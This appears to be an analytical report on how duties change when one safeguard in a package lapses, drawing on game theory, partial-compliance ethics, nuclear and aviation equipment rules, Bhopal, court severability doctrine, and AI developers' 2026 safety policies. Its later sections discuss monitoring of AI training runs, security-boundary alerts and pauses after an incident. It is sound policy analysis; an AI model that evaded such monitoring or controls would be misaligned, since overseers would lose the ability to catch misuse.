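Screening prevents an expected loss of 100 if the other airline screens, but only 70 if it doesn't, because a screened plane may blow up anyway. If screening costs 85, there are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen and each has an expected loss of 85, or neither screens and each has an expected loss of 370. If screening cost less than 70, each airline would gain by screening whether or not the other did. If it cost 110, neither would screen, although both would be much better off if they both did. So when one airline stops screening, the other still benefits from screening, but it has to compare that smaller benefit with the cost.

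### Fifteen students and the lowest number

Even if Hirshleifer's argument is right, people may not reach the better equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested whether they do in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16, and in each round the students chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Students earned more when the lowest number in their group was higher, but choosing a higher number cost them more. If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when another student chose 1 earned only $0.10.

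In the first round, 31 per cent of the students chose 7 and 2 per cent chose 1. After each round they learned the lowest number in their group, and many then chose lower numbers. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1. But when the experimenters removed the extra cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone came to choose 7. Most pairs of students who played together repeatedly also settled on 7.

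The size of the group matters because one lapse removes the protection for everyone. Suppose that each firm pays 2 to keep its safeguard, that protection is worth 6 to each firm if they all keep theirs, and that each firm has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. With one partner, a firm should clearly pay. With eleven partners, the chance that they all keep their safeguards is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. That is below the break-even chance of 1/3, so a firm that cares only about its own profit should lapse, even though all its partners are fairly reliable.

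### How likely must the others be to act?

A firm that ought to consider other people's losses as well as its own needs less confidence that its partner will keep its safeguard. Suppose that protection requires both firms' safeguards and is worth 28 to the public and 6 to each firm, or 40 in total. Keeping a safeguard that costs 2 is then worthwhile if the other firm has more than a 5 per cent chance of keeping its own. A firm that puts the chance at 20 per cent is right that its safeguard would cost it more than it could expect to gain, but it may still be wrong to drop the safeguard.

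The required chance is higher if acting alone does harm. Suppose saving the patient is worth 100 and an agonising death is 25 worse than a painless one. If the chance that Patch will stitch is p, Slice should cut only if 100p is more than 25(1 − p), so p must be above 20 per cent. Patch is certain to be golfing, so Slice shouldn't cut.

Lawford-Smith, in *Non-ideal accessibility*, proposes that people ought to do only what they would probably achieve if they tried, and that the required probability should be lower when more is at stake. Suppose you have a 40 per cent chance of finishing a marathon. You ought to run if a kidnapper will kill your four closest friends unless you finish, but not if finishing would only raise $1,000 for charity from your colleagues. Lawford-Smith illustrates this with thresholds of 20 per cent for the first case and 80 per cent for the second. The calculations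 above suggest a less arbitrary way to choose a threshold, by comparing what success would achieve with the burden of trying and the harm of failing.

Lawford-Smith would also let some of a person's own failures count against their having a duty. Bill, who can't bring himself to take out his rubbish, might then have no duty to do so. This seems too generous for shared safeguards, because it would excuse the unreliable partner as well as the party who can't rely on that partner.

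You may still have some reason to do your part even if the other party certainly won't act. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, discusses George, a chemist with a young family whose only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If he refuses, somebody equally capable will take the job. Woodard thinks refusing would still be rational, because it is George's part in the best thing all the chemists could do, which is to stop this research. The others' unwillingness usually weakens such a reason but doesn't remove it. Slice would have this kind of reason to cut too, but her reason not to hurt the patient is much stronger.

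One of Björnsson's cases suggests that such reasons may count for very little. Two people are trying to rescue a drowning man, and you are too weak to improve their chances. You could instead make things slightly easier for another swimmer, who is about to reach the shore by himself. Helping the swimmer seems better than joining the rescue just to take part. By the same reasoning, if the developer's staff have no records to read, the developer should probably have them vet customers instead.

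A small contribution can matter even when nobody can trace its effect. In another of Björnsson's cases, about 200 people in a town have a gene that puts them at risk of a fatal cancer. Exposing the town to a chemical would raise their average risk from 50 to 52 per cent. That means four more expected deaths, although nobody could say afterwards which people would otherwise have lived. If thousands of customers each have to keep a password safe, one careless customer might add a little to the risk of theft even if no theft is ever traced to her. Her duty depends on that added risk, and the carelessness of others doesn't necessarily reduce it.

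### Promises, inspections and going first

Two firms can sometimes reach the better equilibrium just by talking. If protection requires both safeguards, a firm that plans to let its own lapse gets 0 whatever the other firm does, so it gains nothing from a false promise. But if each safeguard helps on its own and costs 4, a firm that plans to let its own lapse gets 3 when the other firm maintains its safeguard, so it has an incentive to make a false promise.

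A contract can replace trust. In the original needs-both case, suppose both firms agree to pay a penalty of 3 if they lapse. Lapsing then costs a firm 3, while keeping its part costs 2 even if the other firm breaks the agreement. Each firm therefore does better by keeping its part, whatever it expects the other to do.

Inspection helps a firm avoid paying for its own safeguard when the other firm's is missing. Suppose firm A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that firm B will keep its safeguard. If A had to decide without checking, keeping its own safeguard would lose it 0.2 on average, so it would let the safeguard lapse. If A could check first and pay only when B's safeguard was in place, it would have a 30 per cent chance of gaining 4, which is worth 1.2 on average, so it should be willing to pay up to 1.2 for the inspection. But if each firm waits to inspect the other's safeguard before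 paying for its own, neither will have a safeguard to inspect.

One of them has to go first. If A keeps its safeguard where B can see it, B gets 4 if it keeps its own and 0 if it doesn't, so B keeps its safeguard too. A can predict this, so it has good reason to go first. This works only if B can trust that A won't quietly stop later. Going first can also do harm when one party's effort replaces another's. In Laufer and colleagues' two-company model, the company that moved first sometimes stopped investing in safety because a rule forced the other to make up the difference.

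Patch can't stitch before Slice cuts, but she can be in the operating theatre, ready to stitch, before Slice starts. Similarly, the developer shouldn't give customers access through the cloud company until the records start arriving, and it should suspend that access if the records stop. Slice had no such option, because the patient was already ill. A developer that can withdraw its model can't use the cloud company's lapse as an excuse for leaving it available.

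### Doing the other party's share

Sometimes one party could do the other's part as well as its own. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss Peter Singer's case of ten adults beside a pond where ten children are drowning. Any one adult could save all the children, but nine of the adults leave. On what they call the makes-no-difference view, the remaining adult ought to save all ten children if the burden on her is reasonable, just as she would if a fallen tree had kept the other adults away. On the fair-share view, she needn't bear more than her fair share of the burden.

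David Miller defends the fair-share view by pointing out that the adults who left, unlike the tree, are responsible for what they did. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we don't usually refuse to help victims because somebody else is responsible for their trouble. Liam Murphy argues that the duty to help belongs to the whole group, and that each person owes only a share of it, fixed as if everyone were going to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that there is no principled moment at which to fix the shares, since the adults may arrive one after another. And if one adult quickly saved all ten children, the others would seem to be left with a duty to save a child each when no children remained in the water. (Neither Murphy nor Miller says that the last adult may simply leave. Murphy allows that special emergencies may be exceptions, and Miller thinks she has a humanitarian duty, though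 not one of justice.)

Fairness seems more relevant to who should pay than to whether somebody should act. Suppose protection is worth 6 to each firm and needs both safeguards. If firm B lapses, firm A can run both at a cost of 4. A then gets 6 − 4 = 2, which is better than the 0 it would get by giving up. B gets 6 for doing nothing, compared with 4 if it had kept its own safeguard. So if B expects A to step in, it has a reason to lapse.

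Firm A can remove B's reason to lapse and keep the protection if it can make B pay. If B has to repay the 2 that A spent on its safeguard, both firms end up with 4, and B gains nothing by lapsing. If B also has to pay a penalty, it does better to keep its own safeguard. The developer could likewise collect the missing records itself and bill the cloud company, if their contract allows it.

### An excuse or only an explanation?

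A developer that has dismissed the people who read its records may point out that the cloud company had stopped sending any. This might justify the dismissals by showing that they weren't wrong, excuse the developer by showing that they were wrong but not its fault, or only explain why they happened. Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that the line between justification and excuse is less clear than philosophers usually assume, because ignorance, duress and compulsion can affect whether an act was wrong in the first place.

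If the developer had asked for the records, offered to pay for them and learned that they would never come back, dismissing the readers was probably justified. But it still had to replace the monitoring or suspend access if the remaining risk was too high. If the cloud company had falsely told the developer that the records were gone for good, that might at least excuse the dismissals. If the developer knew that one phone call would bring the records back, but didn't make it because it was glad to save the salaries, the cloud company's lapse explains the dismissals but doesn't excuse them. And if the developer had decided to dismiss the readers before it knew the records were missing, the lapse doesn't explain the decision either.

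Another party's lapse is a much weaker defence for a developer that drops a safeguard that works on its own. Vetting customers keeps out some criminals whether or not anyone sends records, so the cloud company's failure gives the developer no reason to stop vetting. Competitors dropping their safeguards is also a weak defence, unless the developer's safeguard worked only alongside theirs or their lapse has made it too burdensome to keep.

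Even a justified lapse may be temporary. If the cloud company starts sending the records again, the developer has to find people to read them.

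## What do safety regulators and courts do when one part of a package fails?

When a pump breaks down at a nuclear plant, the plant's licence already specifies how long the staff may run the plant without it and what they must do in the meantime, so they don't have to work out the answer from the theory of the second best. Airlines have similar instructions for aircraft. Courts face a related problem when they strike down one provision of a law and must decide whether the rest still stands.

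### A broken generator and a deadline

*§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires every US reactor licence to include limits based on an analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident. These include limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum working equipment a plant needs to run safely. If a plant fails to meet one of these conditions, its operator must shut down the reactor or follow the remedial steps in the licence until the plant meets the condition again.

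Most of those steps have deadlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), the template for Westinghouse plants, cover the electricity supply in detail because a reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down. A typical plant has two connections to the grid and two diesel generators.

| What is out of service | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
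| One grid connection | 72 hours |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours to restore one |
| One connection and one generator | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours to restore one |
| Any three of the four | None: prepare to shut down |

An operator that misses a repair deadline has six hours to shut the reactor down and twelve to bring it to a cooler state. Plants with an approved method for calculating risk can extend most repair deadlines to a maximum of 30 days, but the template includes no extension for when both generators are out. That case is presumably urgent because one grid failure could then cut off all the plant's alternating current.

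The operator must also check the remaining equipment more carefully. When one generator fails, the NRC template requires staff to check the grid connections within an hour and then every eight hours. Within about a day, they must either rule out the same fault in the other generator or start it to show it works. They must also watch for equipment, such as a pump, that relies on the broken generator and whose duplicate is also out of service. These extra duties normally end once the generator is working again, just as a conditional duty ends when someone resumes the duty behind it.

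### Combinations that nobody planned for

When no set of instructions fits what has gone wrong, the operator has an hour to prepare for shutdown. Counting from the start of that hour, the operator must shut the reactor down within seven hours and bring it to a cold state within 37. The NRC says this pace limits the stress on hot metal and gives the operator time to warn the people who run the grid.

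So a plant may run with equipment missing only if somebody has already considered that situation. This default is cautious, but it can be crude. According to a proposal to the NRC to change the rule, it applies "without regard to the safety significance" of the fault.

Shutting the reactor down may not help. If the water is too low in the pool where staff are moving used fuel, the right response is to stop moving the fuel, because shutting down the reactor would not make the pool safer.

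A shutdown can also cause problems. The NRC's *Issue 59* compares shutting down with continuing to run when the equipment needed for a safe shutdown is faulty. One danger is losing feedwater, the water supply that normally helps carry heat away. In the records the NRC used, this happened 39 times in 66 plant-years, or about 0.6 times per plant per year. At that rate, running for three more days to finish a repair carries about a 0.5 per cent chance of losing feedwater. If shutting down is more likely than that to cause the same loss, finishing the repair first is safer in this respect.

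### When one system takes others down with it

Much of a plant's equipment depends on other equipment. For example, a pump may need cooling water from a separate system. If the cooling water fails, the pump is out of service too, and the operator could face two sets of instructions with different deadlines.

The support-system rule, LCO 3.0.6, removes this duplication. The operator still counts the pump as out of service, but normally has to follow only the instructions for the cooling water, which should already cover the consequences for the pump. (An older rule that the NRC used for power failures let operators treat the affected equipment as working, provided that its other power source and all its backups were available.)

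The waiver comes with a check. The operator must find out whether the plant can still do everything that its accident analysis relies on. The NRC illustrates this with two identical sets of fifteen systems, A and B. System 1 supports systems 2 and 3. System 2 supports 4 and 5, which in turn support 8, 9, 10 and 11. Suppose system 2 fails in set A, taking the six systems that depend on it out of service. What the plant has lost depends on set B:

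| Also broken in set B | Systems with no working copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| System 11 | 11 |
| System 5 | 5, 10, 11 |
| System 1 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

In the first row, only the deadline for system 2 applies. In the other rows, the plant has lost a safety function, and the operator must follow the instructions for that loss. The check leaves out the chance that something else will break before the repair, which is tolerable only because the repair deadline is short. The operator must also make sure that a series of support failures doesn't keep extending the deadline for the same pump.

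*SFDP Clarifications* (1999), by the industry task force TSTF, discusses a single water tank that supplies both the emergency core cooling and the sprays inside the reactor building. If the tank runs low, the plant loses both, however many pumps it has. The task force wanted operators to follow the instructions for the tank, because whoever wrote them knew what the tank was for. The NRC objected in 1998 that this wasn't right in every case, but later that year it agreed to the idea and suggested changes to the wording. Under the current template, operators use the instructions for the tank if the tank alone caused the loss.

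In the running example, monitoring is partly a support system for staged release. A regulator that copied the nuclear rule would have its instructions for losing monitoring also say what must happen to staged release. It would waive the separate staging requirements only after someone had checked that the developer could still notice misuse another way.

Deadlines also depend on how soon the plant is likely to need the missing part. Snubbers restrain pipes during an earthquake. If they fail on one of two parallel sets of equipment, the operator can wait 72 hours before treating that equipment as out of service, or 12 hours if they fail on both sets. The NRC accepts these delays because an earthquake in so short a time is unlikely.

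### Removing a safeguard on purpose

Operators often take working equipment out of service to maintain it. The same deadlines apply as when equipment breaks, but for years no rule clearly required operators to consider what other equipment was out of service. NRC (1997) reported that inspectors had found many maintenance arrangements that nobody had assessed for safety, including some that significantly raised the risk.

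The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998) proposed requiring operators to assess the combined effect of all missing equipment before starting work, and to use the results to keep the plant out of high-risk arrangements. After public comments, NRC (1999) replaced this with a more flexible duty. The final version, quoted in the NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, requires the operator to "assess and manage the increase in risk" from the work. The NRC repeated this duty in new rules issued in March 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 53.715* (2026).

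The reason for a lapse makes some difference. In explanatory text, the NRC warns operators not to take equipment out of service for "operational convenience", and to look for alternatives if the work would also disable the equipment's backup. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* describes a stricter distinction for plants that calculate their own repair deadlines. An operator that deliberately disables every copy of a required system can't use a calculated deadline. If the copies fail unexpectedly, the operator sometimes can, provided that at least one would still do enough of its job. The same equipment is out of service in both cases, but an operator that plans the work can choose a safer time or arrangement.

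### Aircraft that may fly with something broken

An airliner has so many parts that airlines would cancel a great many flights if everything had to work. Federal aviation rules therefore let an airline fly with certain items out of service if they appear on its minimum equipment list. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline bases its own list on it, which can be stricter but not more lenient. Equipment that affects airworthiness but isn't on the airline's list must work before the aircraft takes off.

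For each item, the list gives the number installed, the number that must work, any conditions, and a category that sets the repair deadline. For category A, the deadline is in the entry. Category B allows three days, C allows ten and D allows 120, not counting the day the fault is found. An entry marked M requires a maintenance procedure, such as locking a part in a safe position, and one marked O requires a change in how the crew operates the aircraft.

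The FAA's standard entry for the cockpit voice recorder, which is in category A, lets an aircraft fly with its only voice recorder broken, provided that the flight data recorder works and the airline repairs the voice recorder within three flight days. A flight day is a day on which the aircraft starts at least one flight. If the voice recorder fails on Monday, the aircraft can fly on Tuesday. But if the data recorder fails on Tuesday evening, the aircraft can't use this entry on Wednesday morning unless someone repairs one of the recorders.

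The two recorders are partial substitutes, because each preserves some evidence if the other is missing. They help investigators learn from an accident afterwards but don't help the crew prevent one on that flight, which may be why the FAA tolerates a gap of a few days. Monitoring similarly helps a developer learn from a release while deciding how fast to widen it.

Other items need a replacement procedure, which can go wrong too. In July 2007 a TAM Airlines Airbus A320 landed in São Paulo with one thrust reverser locked shut. (Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to help slow the aircraft.) The fault was four days old, within the ten days the list allowed. Flight data showed that the thrust lever for that engine was still at its climb setting during the landing. This kept the engine pushing forward and prevented the spoilers on the wings from deploying. The aircraft ran off the runway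 and 199 people died. Brazilian investigators thought a pilot had probably left the lever there by mistake, though they couldn't rule out a mechanical fault.

An aircraft can perform well enough without a reverser, but its crew must handle an unusual landing. Airbus had already simplified the procedure so that pilots moved both levers in the same way, as they would with two working reversers. A developer that replaces automated monitoring with manual checks should likewise ask whether tired staff can carry them out. In the introduction to its master lists, the FAA also tells airlines to consider how several faults might interact and how much extra work they would make for the crew.

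### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Methyl isocyanate is extremely poisonous and reacts violently with water. Roughly 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city. Official death counts have ranged from about 2,000 to more than 5,000, and other estimates are several times higher.

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It had several protections against a leak of this kind:

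| Protection | Its state that night |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the liquid cold | Off since June |
| High-temperature alarm | No use, because the liquid was already warmer than its setting |
| Scrubber to neutralise escaping gas | On standby; accounts differ on whether staff got it working |
| Flare tower to burn off gas | Disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement |
| Water jets to knock down gas | Working, but couldn't reach the height where the gas escaped |
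| Empty reserve tank | Not empty, and staff didn't use it |

Some of these lapses led to others. Turning off the refrigeration let the liquid warm up, which made the alarm useless. An operator who considered each safeguard separately might have had a reason for each decision. For instance, the scrubber seemed less necessary because the plant wasn't making new methyl isocyanate at the time, even though the tanks were still full of it.

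How the water got in is still disputed. Many workers and Indian investigators blamed the washing of nearby pipes, while Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee. The answer matters more for deciding who was at fault than for deciding whether the plant should have kept its protections, since a scrubber has to deal with the gas whatever started the reaction.

Engineers also disagree about how much the missing equipment would have helped. The gas escaped much faster than the scrubber could have handled, and the flare tower may also have been too small. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction and given staff more time. Restoring any one item on the list might therefore not have prevented the disaster, but it could still have helped.

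The refrigeration had been off for about five months, and the plant resumed making pesticide in late November while the flare tower was still out of service. Under rules like the NRC's, the operator could not have left a required item out of service that long without following an approved alternative or stopping operation. The NRC also lets an operator start up a reactor without required equipment only if the rules would let the plant run that way indefinitely, if the operator has assessed and managed the risk, or if a specific exception applies.

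### Laws that lose a provision

When a US court finds one provision of a statute unconstitutional, it has to decide whether the others can stay in force. Lawyers call this question severability. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987).

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and gave some workers who lost their jobs as a result the right to be hired first by other airlines. The Labor Department could write regulations for the hiring scheme, but either house of Congress could veto them. After the Supreme Court ruled that such vetoes were unconstitutional, the airlines argued that the hiring scheme should be struck down too.

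The Court first found that the rest of the scheme could work as a law without the veto, because the airlines' duty to hire these workers barely depended on the regulations. Under the second part of the test, the rest survives unless it is evident that Congress would not have passed it without the veto. Congress had shown little interest in the veto and a great deal in protecting the workers, so the Court left the rest of the scheme in place.

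In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the US Supreme Court made a law stricter by removing an exemption. Congress had banned most automated calls to mobile phones in 1991 and then, in 2015, exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants argued that the exemption favoured one kind of speech over another, and wanted the whole ban struck down. The Court agreed about the exemption but removed only that, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that the ban had worked without the exemption for more than twenty years. He also relied on a clause in which Congress had said the rest of the law should survive if part of it fell.

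Courts sometimes strike down the rest of a package along with the part that failed. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The Court also struck down the surrounding provisions, including a ban on private betting businesses that operated under state law. On its own, that ban would have applied only where a state had made the betting legal, and the Court didn't believe Congress would have wanted that odd result. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the Court should have saved what it could.

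Some judges are wary of asking what Congress would have done, because Congress often never considered the question. Congress can leave instructions in advance, and so can the people who write a safety package. They could state which safeguards must continue if the monitoring ends and which exist only to support it.

### Why the defaults differ

| | What happens to the rest | When everything stops | What the decision relies on |
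|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plants** | The operator keeps and checks it, but the rules waive some duplicate requirements | Repair is late, or no instructions fit | Accident analysis, knowledge of which systems support which, and the plant's current state |
| **Airliners** | The airline keeps it, sometimes with a replacement procedure | Repair is late, or the broken item isn't on the list | Experts' assessment of each item on that type of aircraft |
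| **US statutes** | The court keeps what can work alone | The rest can't work, or Congress clearly wouldn't have wanted it | The text and the lawmakers' likely intentions |

The nuclear and aviation rules allow missing parts only because people have studied those parts in advance. If nobody has, the activity must stop. Courts, by contrast, usually keep as much of a law as they can. They consider only whether the remaining provisions can work as a law and match what Congress wanted, and provisions can pass that test while protecting people poorly. A regulator that applied this severability test to safeguards would still have to find out whether the remaining ones reduced the risk.

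The consequences of stopping also differ. An aircraft at the gate is already safe, so the airline can keep it there until someone fixes the fault. If a court strikes down a whole statute, people may lose protections that had nothing wrong with them. Some dangers continue after the activity stops. Shutting down production at Bhopal did nothing about the poison already in the tanks, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, much as an airline can ground an aircraft. Once other people have copies of the model's weights, the developer's situation is closer to Bhopal's, because stopping its own service leaves much of the danger in place.

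## What do AI developers say they will do when a safeguard is missing?

AI developers mostly write their own rules for missing safeguards and can change them, whereas a reactor operator with a broken generator follows rules that a government agency approved in advance. The developers' rules have to cover cases where their own safeguard is missing and cases where a rival is working without one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that deal with both, and Anthropic's has changed a great deal since 2023.

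### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards and would have to wait if they weren't ready. It revised the policy in October 2024 but kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

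One missing safeguard could therefore trigger a pause, but only if the rest of the package was inadequate without it. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still describes the package it was planning in 2024. It had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring for closer analysis, and a rapid response to newly discovered attacks. If a trusted partner needed looser filters, extra vetting would make up for them. Anthropic also planned to update the classifiers with what the slower monitoring found. If that monitoring had stopped, the classifiers would have kept working but would probably have fallen behind new attacks.

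Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.
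- Governments had moved slowly, so there was little prospect of rules that would bind everyone.
- Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

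Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, because Anthropic had previously dealt with it by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was in doubt. Some safeguards are impossible to build, which is a better reason for not promising them, but a company that can't build a safeguard can still pause. To justify dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic relies on a further argument, that pausing while other developers continue could make the world less safe.

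### When Anthropic's own safeguard is missing

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, access controls and bug bounties. Anthropic may change particular measures as long as the protection remains at least as robust, so if one measure lapses, Anthropic has to replace it.

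Anthropic promises less about more advanced models. If AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it plans to keep records of all its critical development work, search them for signs of trouble and publish what it finds. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It will try not to lower a goal just because it missed the goal.

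Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and the dangers that remain. It must then either keep its practices in line with that description or record and report any noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, though this doesn't apply to temporary changes.

If the developer in the running example had adopted this rule and its monitoring stopped, the developer could comply, at least for a while, by recording the lapse and reporting it later. A Risk Report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may be six months away. If the monitoring stopped just after the date covered by one report, about seven months could pass before the lapse appeared in the next one. A nuclear plant that lost a generator would have to repair it or start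 shutting down within days.

For each report, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, so Anthropic's add little risk, they also need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It therefore has to explain more when it relies on this argument than when one of its own safeguards briefly stops working.

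### Three commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will respond to its competitors' situation. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
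| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and release until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

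None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, so its commitment to delay when it is ahead doesn't apply. Its commitment to delay when every competitor has strong safeguards doesn't apply either, because even one competitor without them releases Anthropic from it.

A close race is also the most likely situation. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Constantin also reports that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic therefore already has highly capable models, but whether it has to delay still depends on what it can find out about its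 rivals.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in a close race. It also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had considered pausing.

Anthropic's commitment to copy better safeguards is easier to defend. It requires Anthropic to do more if even one competitor has done more. OpenAI has a clause about competitors that can instead weaken its safeguards.

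### OpenAI's clause about a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for that level.

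OpenAI doesn't require a fixed package of safeguards. It may argue that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch misuse before it becomes too serious, or that only trustworthy people have access. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for the release as a whole. If OpenAI later finds evidence that they aren't working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient. A missing safeguard therefore leads to a new judgement of the total risk. The group may recommend further safeguards or a more limited release, but it tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leaders decide whether to follow them.

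The framework has a separate provision for rivals. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It may do so only if:

1. it has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done;
2. it judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
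4. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

The last condition barely constrains OpenAI if the rival has almost no safeguards, because nearly anything would be more protective. The main constraint then has to be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Making the change in public at least lets critics examine it.

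A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't attach the four conditions to that step. If the group judged a safeguard unnecessary because a rival's model was already available without one, OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

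OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, doesn't repeat the clause. Under it, OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough further safeguards. But the framework also states that OpenAI will continue to use the *Preparedness Framework*, so leaving out the clause didn't cancel it. In September 2026 OpenAI was still classifying models under the older framework. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

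Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework and didn't set conditions like OpenAI's. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, a governance body had to approve the case that it was safe before general release.

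| | Its own safeguard is missing | A rival's safeguard is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Replace an existing protection against weapons misuse; otherwise report the change and judge the risk again | Judge the risk again, with extra approval if the rival's risk weighs heavily; delay only in the situations listed |
| **OpenAI** | Judge the risk again; halt work on a Critical model if no suitable safeguards have been specified | May lower its own requirements, on four conditions |
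| **Google DeepMind** | Judge the safety case again before general release | May not adopt some of the safeguards itself |

None of the three developers has to pause automatically whenever one safeguard lapses. That is reasonable when the remaining safeguards are good enough. But companies rarely show publicly how they decide this, and the people deciding work for a company that loses money by pausing.

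### What the companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to gaps in its own safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case whether work could safely resume. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

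OpenAI took a similar approach when it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while other work on the model continued. This is more targeted than pausing everything, and it gives staff a reason to install the missing controls quickly. The wording of the rule also matters, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. A company that can write a new standard quickly may not have to stop for long.

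OpenAI also set a deadline, somewhat like those for nuclear plants. If its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Anthropic has also delayed releases and training because its safeguards weren't good enough. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It also delayed the first main stage of training its next models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei described Anthropic's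 recent steps as voluntary.

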